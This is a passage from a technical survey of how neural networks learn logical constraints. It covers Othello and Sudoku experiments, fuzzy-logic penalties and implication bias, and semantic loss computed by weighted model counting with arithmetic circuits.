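Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer Transformer to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and each move was just one of 60 symbols. One version learned from 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves, and another from about 140,000 games between real players. The researchers then checked whether the move that the model ranked highest was legal:

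| Model | Illegal moves |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% |
| Trained on real games | 5.17% |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% |

At a rate of 0.01%, the model would choose an illegal move about once in 170 full-length games. Memory of the training games does not explain this low rate. The researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of the possible games, from the training data. The model still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time when tested on games with that opening.

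The model had also built an internal representation of the board. Small classifiers trained to read the state of each square from the model's activations were wrong for only 1.7% of squares. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. The labels contained only moves, but tracking the board helps predict which moves are legal.

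### Filling in a Sudoku

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear once in every row, column and three-by-three box. Since a proper puzzle has only one solution, any other way of filling the empty cells breaks a rule, so the violation rate is the share of puzzles the network gets wrong.

The usual loss is a poor guide to that rate. A grid with a few wrong cells breaks the rules but may have a very small loss, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constraints-Guided Diffusion Reasoner for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. The hardest puzzles in their data have 17 given digits and 64 empty cells. A network that got each empty cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 53% of those puzzles. To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each cell right 99.98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second training stage that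 rewards the network only when the whole grid is correct.

Other researchers have kept the ordinary cell-by-cell labels and changed the network. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 27 million weights on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection chosen to be hard for programs that work by trial and error. Their network runs the same layers repeatedly to revise its answer. It solved 55% of the test puzzles, while a network of similar size that answered in a single pass solved none.

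In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified the design to a two-layer network with 5 million weights. The network keeps a draft solution and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. During training, a loss compares the draft with the correct solution after every round. This network solved 87.4% of the test puzzles, compared with 74.7% for a version with attention, the mechanism that Transformers use to relate different parts of the input.

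These networks never received the rules of Sudoku, but their training data reflected some knowledge of them. The researchers made more puzzles from the original 1,000 by shuffling digits, rows and columns in ways that keep a solution valid, and choosing those shuffles requires knowing the rules.

Ren and Liu (2026) report in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* that the hierarchical model could fail on a Sudoku puzzle with only one empty cell. Its training set consisted of hard puzzles, so a nearly complete grid was unfamiliar. They raised its score on Sudoku-Extreme from 54.5% to 96.9% by adding more varied training data and combining answers from several altered versions of each puzzle and several copies of the model. About three answers in a hundred still break a rule, whereas an ordinary Sudoku solver makes no errors.

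### Good predictions without a coherent map or law

A model can also give legal answers on familiar inputs without having learned the structure behind them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and the directions taken at each intersection, but the models never received a map. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some random variation, and a third from random walks. The next turn that each model predicted as most likely was legal almost 100% of the time.

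The researchers then tested whether these predictions reflected a consistent map. Two journeys that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination also have the same legal continuations, even if they took different routes there. The model trained on shortest routes treated such pairs alike only about 10% of the time, and the model trained on random walks about half the time. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's routes, it contained streets that do not exist, including some that would have to pass over others.

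The lack of a coherent map mattered once journeys left the usual route. When the researchers forced the models to take a random legal turn at about 1% of steps, the share of journeys that the shortest-route model completed legally fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. The random-walk model's share hardly fell, although its map was not fully consistent either.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later applied a similar idea to physics. The researchers trained a Transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They used a program to search for formulas that matched the model's answers.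 The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

This result shows that a model can predict accurately without having learned the law that generated the data. It is not a violation in the sense used for ROAD-R, since the predicted orbits were accurate and no label included a force. The same study found a milder version of the problem in Othello. Models trained to predict moves tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. That is enough to play legally, but it would not help answer questions about the board, such as who has more discs.

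### What separates the successes from the failures

Some types of rule are clearly harder for networks to learn than others. In the experiments on modular arithmetic, the networks learned some formulas but never learned x³ + xy² + y, although the table was the same size. A short rule is not necessarily easy to learn. Sudoku's rules fit in one sentence, and checking a finished grid is trivial, but finding a puzzle's only solution takes a long chain of steps that depend on one another. This may be why networks that revise their answers do so much better than a network that answers in one pass.

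The Othello and Manhattan experiments both suggest that broader data coverage helps a network learn the rules. Random play and random walks include many legal moves that a good player or driver would never choose. Without those moves, the training data don't distinguish illegal moves from unwise ones. However, neither experiment separates the effect of coverage from that of quantity. The random Othello games outnumbered the real ones by more than 100 to one. The random-walk taxi model was much larger than the shortest-route model and had about 30 times as many training journeys. Removing one Othello opening from the training data did little harm, so coverage need not be complete if the remaining examples involve the same rule.

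Comparisons between architectures are cleaner. The plain and sequential models learned from the same labels on all 11 multi-label datasets, and on four of them the sequential models reduced the violation rate from between 10% and 20% to almost zero. On Sudoku-Extreme, networks trained on the same 1,000 puzzles scored 0% or 87%, depending on the architecture. These results rule out the general claim that networks cannot learn constraints from data.

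ROAD-R was a hard case in most of these respects. It has many rules and few videos showing which combinations are possible, and the networks trained on it score each label separately. Buleshnyi and colleagues call it an important next test for their sequential model. Running that model on the same boxes, and counting contradictions and missing labels separately, would show how much of the 90% comes from the output layer.

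## Turning rules into penalties with fuzzy logic

Engineers can write a rule into the training loss instead of relying on the network to learn it from data. Gradient descent needs a number that changes gradually with the network's outputs, but a formula in ordinary logic is either true or false. Fuzzy logic instead gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Logicians often use it for vague statements such as "this person is tall". In a neural network, the degree of truth of "this light is red" is the output for Red.

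### Three versions of "and" and "or"

If A has truth a, then ¬A has truth 1 − a. For "and", several functions agree with ordinary logic when their inputs are exactly 0 or 1 but differ in between. Logicians call these functions t-norms. Each t-norm has a matching "or", because "A or B" means the same as "not (not A and not B)". Three pairs are in common use, and the last column applies them to the traffic light with Red = 0.8 and Green = 0.6:

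| Version | A ∧ B | A ∨ B | Truth of ¬(Red ∧ Green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 |

The penalty for a rule is 1 minus its truth, and training minimises

L = L_labels + λ Σₖ (1 − tₖ)

where tₖ is the truth of rule k and the weight λ sets how much the rules count relative to the labels. With the product version and λ = 1, the loss for the traffic light rises from 1.14 to 1.62. Unlike the terms of the cross-entropy, the added 0.48 depends on Red and Green jointly.

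The three versions correct outputs of 0.8 for Red and 0.6 for Green differently. The product penalty is Red × Green, so its gradient is 0.6 for Red and 0.8 for Green, and gradient descent lowers Green faster. The Gödel penalty is the smaller of the two outputs, so gradient descent lowers only Green. The Łukasiewicz penalty is Red + Green − 1, so gradient descent lowers both outputs equally until they sum to 1. They end at 0.6 and 0.4, which gives the admissible prediction {Red}.

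The Łukasiewicz penalty is 0 once the outputs sum to 1 or less, which helps in the glare example, where 0.5 is the correct output for both colours. The product and Gödel penalties there are 0.25 and 0.5, and training can remove them only by pushing one output to 0, which would be false certainty about that lamp.

A penalty can also work against a correct label. If the light is red, the label's gradient for Red's score is −0.2, as before, while the Łukasiewicz penalty adds +0.16λ. The training step therefore raises Red's score when λ = 1 but lowers it when λ = 2. When an image has no labels, the penalty is the only training signal, so the network can still learn something from the rule.

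### Rules that cover a whole dataset

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) extends the calculation from one example to many. Each predicate, such as Red(x), is a function, typically a network, that takes an object's numerical features and outputs a degree of truth. The variable x stands for a finite list of examples. To evaluate ∀x ¬(Red(x) ∧ Green(x)), where ∀x means "for every x", the program computes the rule's degree of truth for each example and combines the results. A rule can also relate several objects. For example, "If x is a friend of y, then y is a friend of x" needs a truth value for every pair. Users can restrict a rule to examples that meet a condition, such as people under ten. They can also match two lists item by item, such as capitals and their countries, and skip the other combinations.

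Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen showed in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) that joining all the examples with "and" can leave the network with almost nothing to learn from. With the Gödel version, only the example with the lowest truth value has a gradient, and it may be a genuine exception to the rule. With the Łukasiewicz version, the gradient is zero unless the average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of examples. The average of ten random truth values is that high about once in 3.6 million cases.

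The product version works better if the program adds up the logarithms of the truths. The result has the same form as cross-entropy, since a label is a statement such as "this light is red", with the penalty −ln p. Another option is 1 − √(average of (1 − t)²), which gives more weight to examples that badly break the rule. Badreddine and colleagues added this kind of average to their framework.

Van Krieken and colleagues place semantic-based regularisation in the same family. Regularisation methods, such as weight decay, constrain a network beyond fitting its labels. Semantic-based regularisation does this with logical formulas about what the outputs mean.

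In *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network*, Upreti and Belle (2026) added a Logic Tensor Network to a generator, a network that produces synthetic data. In one task, every generated point had to lie near the centre of a cell in a two-by-two grid, and each cell had to contain at least one point. In another, the program raised a rule's weight when the rule's truth value fell below 0.3 and lowered the weight when the value exceeded 0.8. Upreti and Belle report that this generator followed the rules better than an ordinary one.

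However, their published formulas for "every" and "at least one" appear to be swapped. For a batch with one point that fully satisfies the rule and one that fails completely, they give "every point satisfies the rule" a truth value of 0.71 and "at least one point does" a truth value of 0.29.

### Costs in DL2 and teacher-student training

DL2, which Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces degrees of truth with penalties. The penalty is 0 if a statement holds and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. For v ≤ c, it is max(v − c, 0). This suits rules about quantities, such as the rule that a person's risk of diabetes within five years can't exceed their risk within ten. If a model predicts 12% for five years and 9% for ten, the penalty is 0.03, and gradient descent lowers the five-year risk and raises the ten-year one.

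DL2 adds the penalties of A and B to score "A and B", and multiplies them to score "A or B", so "A or B" has zero penalty if either part holds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, object that a lower penalty does not always mean the outputs are closer to satisfying the rule. If A has a penalty of 2 and B has a penalty of 3, "A or B" has a penalty of 6, although it is easier to satisfy than A alone.

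One test of DL2 used a network that predicts the shortest distance between points in a graph. The rules were that the distance is the same in both directions and that a detour is never shorter. DL2 raised the share of satisfied constraints from 43.9% to 65.3%, but the mean squared error also rose, from 8.90 to 14.21.

Teacher-student training puts the rules in an extra set of training targets. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016), Hu, Ma and colleagues call the network p the student and derive a teacher q from it at each training step:

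q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(−C Σₖ λₖ (1 − tₖ(x, y)))

The teacher starts from the student's probability for each answer y and reduces it according to how badly that answer breaks the rules. C sets the overall strength of the reduction, and λₖ is the confidence in rule k. The student then learns partly from the true labels and partly from the teacher's probabilities, and the teacher's share grows during training.

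For the traffic light, independent outputs of 0.8 for Red and 0.6 for Green give "both" a probability of 48%. With Cλ = 2, the teacher reduces this to 11%, and its overall probabilities are 66% for Red and 32% for Green. If λ is infinite, the rule is hard, and the teacher's probabilities match those of the three-output softmax.

Hu and colleagues used the method to classify sentences as positive or negative. Their rule was that an "A but B" sentence should have the same sentiment as B. Suppose the network gives B a 90% probability of being positive. The rule then has a truth value of 0.95 if the whole sentence is positive and 0.55 if it is negative. With Cλ = 5, if the student gives the whole sentence a 50% probability of being positive, the teacher gives it 88%.

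Both the student and the teacher beat the same network trained on labels alone. The teacher was generally more accurate than the student, but the student can make predictions without evaluating any rules.

### Which operators work best

The product version did better in two comparisons on handwritten digits. Van Krieken and colleagues labelled 1% of the training images and supplied rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy. Adding the rules gave 96.5% with product operators, 95.3% with Gödel and 94.9% with Łukasiewicz. The rules had a weight of 10 in the product version and 1 in the others, so the operators were not the only difference.

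In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks to recognise digits when only the sum of each pair was labelled. Digit accuracy was 91.7% with the product version, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. They attribute the poor Gödel result to its gradient, which reaches only one input at a time. Gödel had narrowly beaten Łukasiewicz in the earlier experiment, so which of the two comes second depends on the task.

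Van Krieken and colleagues found the largest improvements when they mixed operators from different families. The usual laws of logic no longer hold for such mixtures.

### Equivalent rules with different penalties

People can write the same constraint in many equivalent ways, as Giunchiglia and colleagues note in their survey. In ordinary logic the choice makes no difference, but in fuzzy logic it can change the penalty. "Exactly one of red and green" has at least two natural wordings, which give these truths for outputs of 0.8 and 0.6:

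| Version | (Red or Green) and not both | (Red and not Green) or (Green and not Red) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gödel | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If the two outputs are independent probabilities, the chance that exactly one label is present is 0.44 under either wording, and probability-based losses use that number.

Even a statement that cannot be false may incur a penalty. When Red is 0.8, "Red or not Red" has truth 0.84 in the product version and 0.80 in the Gödel version. Training on it would make the network more certain without adding any information about the image. The Łukasiewicz version correctly gives 1, but it can fail to penalize a rule violation. He, Dai and Li (2022) point out in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that a long Łukasiewicz "or" can be almost fully true when every part is nearly false. With ten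 agent labels at 0.1 each, the ROAD-R rule that every box must have an agent would have truth 1, even though the network predicts no agent.

### Denying the premise

The rule "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist" is the clause ¬Crossing ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist. Suppose a network gives Crossing 0.7, Pedestrian 0.3 and Cyclist 0.2. The clause's Łukasiewicz truth value is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8. Lowering Crossing by 0.1 increases this value as much as raising Pedestrian or Cyclist by 0.1. The network can therefore remove the entire penalty by lowering Crossing to 0.5. It then predicts no labels, even if the box shows a pedestrian crossing the road. The product version has the same problem, because lowering Crossing helps as much as raising Pedestrian.

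If all three outputs move by equal amounts, the Łukasiewicz truth value reaches 1 when they are about 0.63, 0.37 and 0.27. The penalty is then zero, but with a threshold of 0.5 the prediction is {Crossing}, which still breaks the rule.

Denying the premise is logically valid and often the right correction. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a network that labels an object as a raven but not black, which breaks the rule "all ravens are black". The network has more likely mislabelled some other object as a raven than got a real raven's colour wrong, because most non-black things are not ravens. In their digit experiment, the product version put 92% of its rule gradient on premises. About 99% of that premise gradient was in the right direction, but random guessing would do about as well, since two random images rarely both show a given digit.

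These corrections become a problem when they outweigh those from the few examples to which the rule applies. In the product version, A → B has truth 1 − a + ab. When a and b are both near 0, the gradient pushes a down at almost full strength and leaves b nearly unchanged. Each irrelevant example therefore trains the network to lower the premise's truth value further. He et al. call this implication bias and show that the common fuzzy implications share it.

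They demonstrated it on artificial data in which each point had a colour and a shape, and every blue point was a circle. The network trained on shape labels and one rule, Blue → Circle. It had identified the colours correctly before this training, but afterwards it classified no points as blue. With the rule reversed to Circle → Blue, it also misclassified labelled shapes.

### Attempts to prevent it

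He and colleagues reduce the influence of examples on which a rule has only a small loss, since most of these are irrelevant to the rule. One version ignores losses below a threshold, and another squares each loss, which shrinks small gradients more than large ones. They tested both on pictures from CIFAR-10 arranged into addition equations, with each of the ten classes standing for a digit. With one labelled picture per class, an ordinary fuzzy loss gave 19% accuracy, and either change raised it to 86%.

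The benefit almost disappeared with weaker rules. On CIFAR-100, where the rules were of the form "sharks are fish", the network reached 45.2% without rules, 44.5% with the ordinary fuzzy loss and 45.6% with the best version, using ten labelled pictures per class. He and colleagues explain that knowing a picture shows a fish isn't enough to tell which fish it is.

Li and colleagues instead make the network learn how each example should satisfy the rule. In their method, the cost of "A or B" is a weighted average,

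τ · cost(A) + (1 − τ) · cost(B)

and training adjusts the weight τ along with the network. The method also replaces the fixed λ with a weight that adapts to the current size of the violations.

Their main test removed the label from every handwritten 6 in the training data and supplied a rule: if an image looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. DL2 satisfied the rule on 91.3% of the sixes, always in this way, and recognised none of them. Four other methods also recognised none. The method with learned weights recognised 97.7%, and its accuracy over all digits was 98.8%, compared with 89.4% for training without the rule.

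On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues also measured how often three networks' predictions satisfied a rule about broader categories. Their method raised the rate from 40–63% to 81–88%. DL2 raised it for two of the networks but lowered it from 63.0% to 31.2% for the third.

A later experiment did not reproduce the result on sixes. Takemura and Inoue reran the test with 10,000 training examples and five passes through the data, and the method of Li and colleagues recognised 0.0% of the sixes. The short training may explain some of the difference. A Logic Tensor Network recognised 7.8% of the sixes and avoided the premise on 99.6% of the sixes.

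Takemura and Inoue's own method, which encodes all the rules in a single matrix, recognised 92.3%. It uses the Łukasiewicz "and", so that operator does not by itself make a network treat premises as false. In the reverse test, where the nines were unlabelled, the method's score fell to 65.6%. DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, scored higher on both tests, with 97.7% and 96.2%.

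*Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic* (Li and Srikumar, 2019) builds the rule into a layer of the network instead of using a penalty. When the premise is likely, the layer changes the raw score of the conclusion. For Red → ¬Green with a strength of 2, a Red output of 0.8 subtracts 1.6 from Green's raw score, which lowers Green's output from 0.6 to 0.23. Since the loss contains no term for the rule, the network can't reduce a rule penalty by lowering its Red output.

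Li and Srikumar applied this to a network that answers questions about a text, adding a rule that the network should match related words. The rule raised the network's score from 57.5 to 61.5 when they used a tenth of the training data, and from 75.7 to 77.4 when they used all of it. The rule is a soft constraint at any finite strength, because the learned weights can still outweigh it.

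## Turning rules into probabilities with model counting

Fuzzy penalties depend on the wording of a rule because they combine the truth values of its parts one connective at a time. Semantic loss evaluates the rule as a whole. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds when each label is drawn independently, using the probabilities the network outputs.

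### The loss for a traffic light

With outputs of 0.8 for Red and 0.6 for Green, the four combinations have these probabilities:

| Combination | Probability | Obeys ¬(Red ∧ Green) |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | yes |
| Green only | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | yes |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | yes |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | no |

The rule holds with probability 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.52, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.52 ≈ 0.65. For any rule and any number of labels, the definition is

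L(rule, p) = −ln Σ_{y obeys the rule} Π_{i: yᵢ = 1} pᵢ · Π_{i: yᵢ = 0} (1 − pᵢ)

The sum runs over the admissible combinations y, and each product is the probability of one of them. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss on the labels. In the example, the gradient of the added loss is +0.18 for Red's score and +0.37 for Green's. If the light is red, the gradient of the label loss is −0.2 for Red and +0.6 for Green. With a weight of 1, the two gradients almost cancel for Red, while Green's score falls faster than it would from the labels alone.

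"Exactly one of n labels" has a simple formula. It allows n combinations, one for each label i that is present while all the others are absent. Such a combination has probability pᵢ times (1 − pⱼ) for every other label j. No two of these combinations can occur together, so their probabilities add:

L(exactly one, p) = −ln Σᵢ pᵢ Π_{j ≠ i} (1 − pⱼ)

For Red and Green the sum is 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44, and the loss is 0.82.

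### What exactness buys

The product version of fuzzy logic gives 0.48 for the same rule when it is written as two clauses. "Red or Green" has truth 0.92, "not both" has truth 0.52, and their product is 0.48. Multiplying would be correct if the clauses were independent, but they share both labels. The first fails only when neither label is present and the second only when both are, so they never fail together. Their probabilities of failing, 0.08 and 0.48, therefore add up to 0.56, and the rule holds with probability 0.44. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) state in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* that, in general, the product version computes the probability a set of clauses would have if all the clauses were independent.

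Equivalent formulas have the same semantic loss because they allow the same combinations. "Red or not Red" has a loss of 0 because it cannot be false. Making a rule stricter never lowers its loss. The rule "Red" has a loss of −ln p, the same as the cross-entropy for that label, so the losses for rules and labels are on the same scale.

Xu and colleagues prove that only this function and its multiples have all the properties they require. The result is less surprising given that one of those properties is, in effect, that the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up, so the requirements already include much of probability theory.

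The calculation is exact only if the outputs are independent. In the glare example, the rule "exactly one" has a loss of 0.69 even when the outputs are correct at 0.5. As with the product penalty, training can remove this loss only by making the network falsely certain.

### From a formula to a circuit

In logic, a model of a formula is an assignment that satisfies it. Weighted model counting adds up the probabilities of all the models, and the semantic loss contains this sum. Computing it one model at a time would take almost five million products for each box in ROAD-R.

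The structure of the rules can reduce this work. Dierckx's doctoral thesis, *Rule Induction and Approximate Symbolic Guidance in Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), gives an example with four road labels and two rules: anything that pushes an object must be a pedestrian, and no light is both red and green. Nine of the 16 label combinations obey both rules, but because the rules share no labels, a program can compute a three-term sum for each rule and multiply the results.

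Knowledge compilation looks for such savings automatically. It rewrites a formula as an arithmetic circuit, a graph of sums and products that computes the weighted model count. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, in *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits*, illustrate it with the formula

(¬x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

and probabilities of 0.99 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and 0.65 for x₃. The compiler splits the problem on x₁:

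- If x₁ is true, the first clause requires x₃, which also satisfies the second clause. This branch is the product 0.99 × 0.65 = 0.6435.
- If x₁ is false, the first clause holds and the second still needs x₂ or x₃. Either x₂ is true (0.5), or x₂ is false and x₃ is true (0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325). The branch is 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.325) = 0.00825.

The circuit has a sum at the top and these two products below it. The second product contains a smaller sum, and the probabilities are the inputs at the bottom. Evaluating the circuit once from bottom to top gives 0.6435 + 0.00825 = 0.65175, the probability that the formula holds.

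One pass down the circuit gives the gradient. It starts with 1 at the top. A sum passes its number unchanged to each of its inputs, while a product passes each input its number multiplied by the values of the other inputs. Where a probability enters the circuit in several places, the contributions add. For x₁, the left branch contributes 0.65 and the right branch contributes −0.825, which is negative because that branch contains 1 − x₁. The derivative is therefore −0.175, so raising the probability of x₁ would make the formula less likely to hold. The same pass gives 0.0035 for x₂ and 0.995 for x₃, and backpropagation carries these derivatives into the network.

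Replacing "and" with × and "or" with + in the original formula would give the wrong probability, (0.01 + 0.65) × (0.5 + 0.65) = 0.759. Adding is correct only when the alternatives exclude each other, and multiplying only when the parts share no variables. The compiler rearranges the formula until both conditions hold everywhere. The product version of fuzzy logic gives the original formula a truth value of 0.54, well below the true probability, because both clauses depend on x₃.

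The circuit depends on the rules but not on the network's outputs, so an engineer can compile it once before training and then feed in new probabilities at every step.

### Why counting is hard

Deciding whether a formula has any model is already NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. Weighted model counting has to account for all the models and is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the formula, and compilation runs out of time or memory.

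Many useful rules are much easier to compute than the worst case. A circuit for "exactly one of n" takes a number of steps proportional to n, while computing the formula above directly takes about n². Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt included the ROAD-R rules as an easier benchmark, and an existing compiler produced exact gradients for those rules.

Computing only the gradient is also hard. The derivative for a label equals the rule's probability when the label is present minus its probability when the label is absent. In the example, this was 0.65 − 0.825. A program that could compute these derivatives quickly could therefore also count models quickly. Maene and colleagues prove that even approximating the gradient to within a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard.

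### Estimating the gradient from samples

A program can estimate the probability that a rule holds by drawing random combinations of labels according to the network's outputs and counting how many are admissible. This works badly early in training, when the outputs are uncertain. If all 41 ROAD-R outputs were 0.5, only about one draw in 440,000 would be admissible. A sample of 10,000 draws would have roughly a 2% chance of including any admissible combinations, and without one it gives no information about which way to change the outputs.

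Sampled gradients become more accurate as the network becomes more confident. In an experiment with sums of four-digit handwritten numbers, Maene and colleagues found that sampled gradients became accurate after about 700 training steps. But the researchers had used exact gradients to train the network up to that point, so the experiment does not show that sampling alone could have trained it that far.

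Their own method, WeightME, samples only admissible combinations, in proportion to their probabilities. If a label appears in these samples more often than the probability the network gives it, the gradient raises that probability. The number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the formula, but finding them takes a lot of computation because it requires repeated calls to a solver for an NP-complete problem.

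The team compared the direction of several gradient estimates with that of the exact gradient at the start of training. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. On the ROAD-R rules, WeightME scored 0.96, the product version of fuzzy logic 0.92, the Gödel version 0.19, and plain sampling with 10,000 draws 0.01. So although the product penalty depends on how the rules are worded, it starts training on these rules in nearly the right direction and takes much less computation. On harder formulas from model-counting competitions, the product version's average score fell to between 0.54 and 0.64.

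A good first step does not ensure that training will succeed. The team also tried to maximise the probability of 33 of the easier competition formulas, each with fewer than 1,000 variables. None of the fast approximations succeeded consistently, although exact solvers handle these formulas easily. None of the more careful approximations, including WeightME, finished every competition formula within five minutes per gradient. However, the team chose only formulas that an exact solver could handle, so the comparison favours exact methods and leaves open which approximation is best when exact methods fail.

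### Stopping early with bounds

Another response is to search through the combinations but stop early. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) fixes one variable at a time and checks whether the choices so far already settle the outcome. If they do, it counts or discards all the remaining combinations at once. It never builds the full formula or circuit. The team tested the exact version on sums of numbers whose digits are uncertain, a standard task for logic programs that use the same kind of counting. It solved sums of seven or more digits, on which the established system ProbLog ran out of time.

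The approximate version can stop at any time and still give guaranteed bounds on the probability. Suppose the program has explored only the case where x₁ is true in the three-variable formula. This case contributes 0.99 × 0.65 = 0.6435 to the probability that the formula is true and 0.99 × 0.35 = 0.3465 to the probability that it is false. The remaining 0.01 is undecided, so the probability that the formula is true lies between 0.6435 and 0.6535. Using the midpoint as the estimate gives an error of at most 0.005.

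A tight bound on the probability can still give a wrong gradient. Dierckx and colleagues show this by stopping the search slightly later, when only the case with x₁ and x₂ both false is unexplored. A circuit for the successes found so far gives a lower bound of 0.6485, close to the true 0.65175. But its derivative with respect to the probability of x₁ is +0.15, while the true one is −0.175, so training on this circuit would push that probability in the wrong direction. The missing case contributes little probability because x₁ is almost certainly true, but it changes the gradient substantially because it can succeed only when x₁ is false.

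Their method, LUBAC, builds a second circuit from the failures found during the search. Subtracting the probability of these failures from 1 gives an upper bound, here 0.6535, whose derivative with respect to x₁ is −0.35. Averaging this with the first circuit's derivative gives −0.1, which has the right sign. They also prove a limit on how far the average can be from the true derivative. In this example the limit is 0.25, so the true derivative could be anywhere from −0.35 to +0.15, and the limit alone is not enough to determine its sign.

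They tested the method by learning the probabilities in three Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables that influence one another. The table shows the average error on test queries after 150 seconds of compilation per query, or up to ten minutes for exact circuits:

| Network | Lower bound only | Upper bound only | Both | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munin | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.096 |
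| Pigs | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.044 |
| Water | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.047 |

Exact circuits did worst because the team had to drop every training query that the compiler could not finish in time. Using both bounds was best on two networks, but on Munin the lower bound alone was much better, so the danger of reversed gradients does not always materialise. In these experiments, the team adjusted the probabilities directly, without a neural network to produce them. In *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), a summary for a wider audience on AIhub, the team lists tests in complete neurosymbolic systems as future work and acknowledges that the bounds can be loose.

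### Running circuits on graphics processors

Even after compilation succeeds, running the circuit can be slow. Graphics processors, which train most neural networks, are fast when they can do many similar calculations at once. But an arithmetic circuit is an irregular graph, and the usual software evaluates it one node at a time.

*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) sorts a circuit's nodes into layers, so that each layer depends only on values from the one before it. Where a connection would skip a layer, KLay inserts a node that passes the value along unchanged. It also merges duplicate parts of the circuit. The processor can then compute a whole layer at once by looking up the required values and adding or multiplying them in groups.

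The largest test used a circuit of 1.1 million nodes for finding paths across a 12-by-12 map. Running the passes up and down the circuit one node at a time took 11.5 seconds on an ordinary processor and 18.9 seconds on a graphics processor for a batch of 128 examples. KLay took 1.6 milliseconds on the graphics processor, less than the 2.8 milliseconds taken by the neural network in the same task.

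KLay does not make the circuit easier to compile or stop it from growing as the problem gets larger. For sums of handwritten numbers, the KLay circuit had 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and just over a million for three.

### Can exact inference scale?

In a paper from an October 2026 workshop, Marra and colleagues call it a misconception in the field that probabilistic circuits and neurosymbolic AI "cannot scale". They say the computational burden depends on the problem's structure, how a system represents it and how much accuracy it needs. Faster hardware, sampling and early stopping each reduce a different part of that burden.

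One protein design system trained on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids. It avoided the global count over all combinations by using pseudo-likelihood, which scores each variable given the values of the others. This replaces one enormous sum with many small ones, but it no longer gives the exact probability of the whole combination.

The example supports Marra and colleagues' general defence of neurosymbolic AI better than it supports exact counting. They accept that circuits can grow exponentially in the worst case and that exact inference can remain hard. An engineer with a fixed set of rules can find out whether exact counting is practical by trying to compile them. The ROAD-R rules, with 41 labels and 243 clauses, do compile, but some of the Bayesian-network queries did not compile in ten minutes.

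### The original experiments

Xu and colleagues first used semantic loss to train image classifiers with few labels. An unlabelled image contributes nothing to cross-entropy, but the rule "exactly one class" still applies to it. Semantic loss is lowest when the network gives one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0, so it pushes the network towards a confident prediction.

In a test on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, 100 training images had labels and the rest were used without them. Adding the rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, close to the 98.9% of the best method in the comparison. On a similar collection of clothing pictures, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 86.7%. With all the labels, the rule made almost no difference because the network already satisfied it on nearly every training image.

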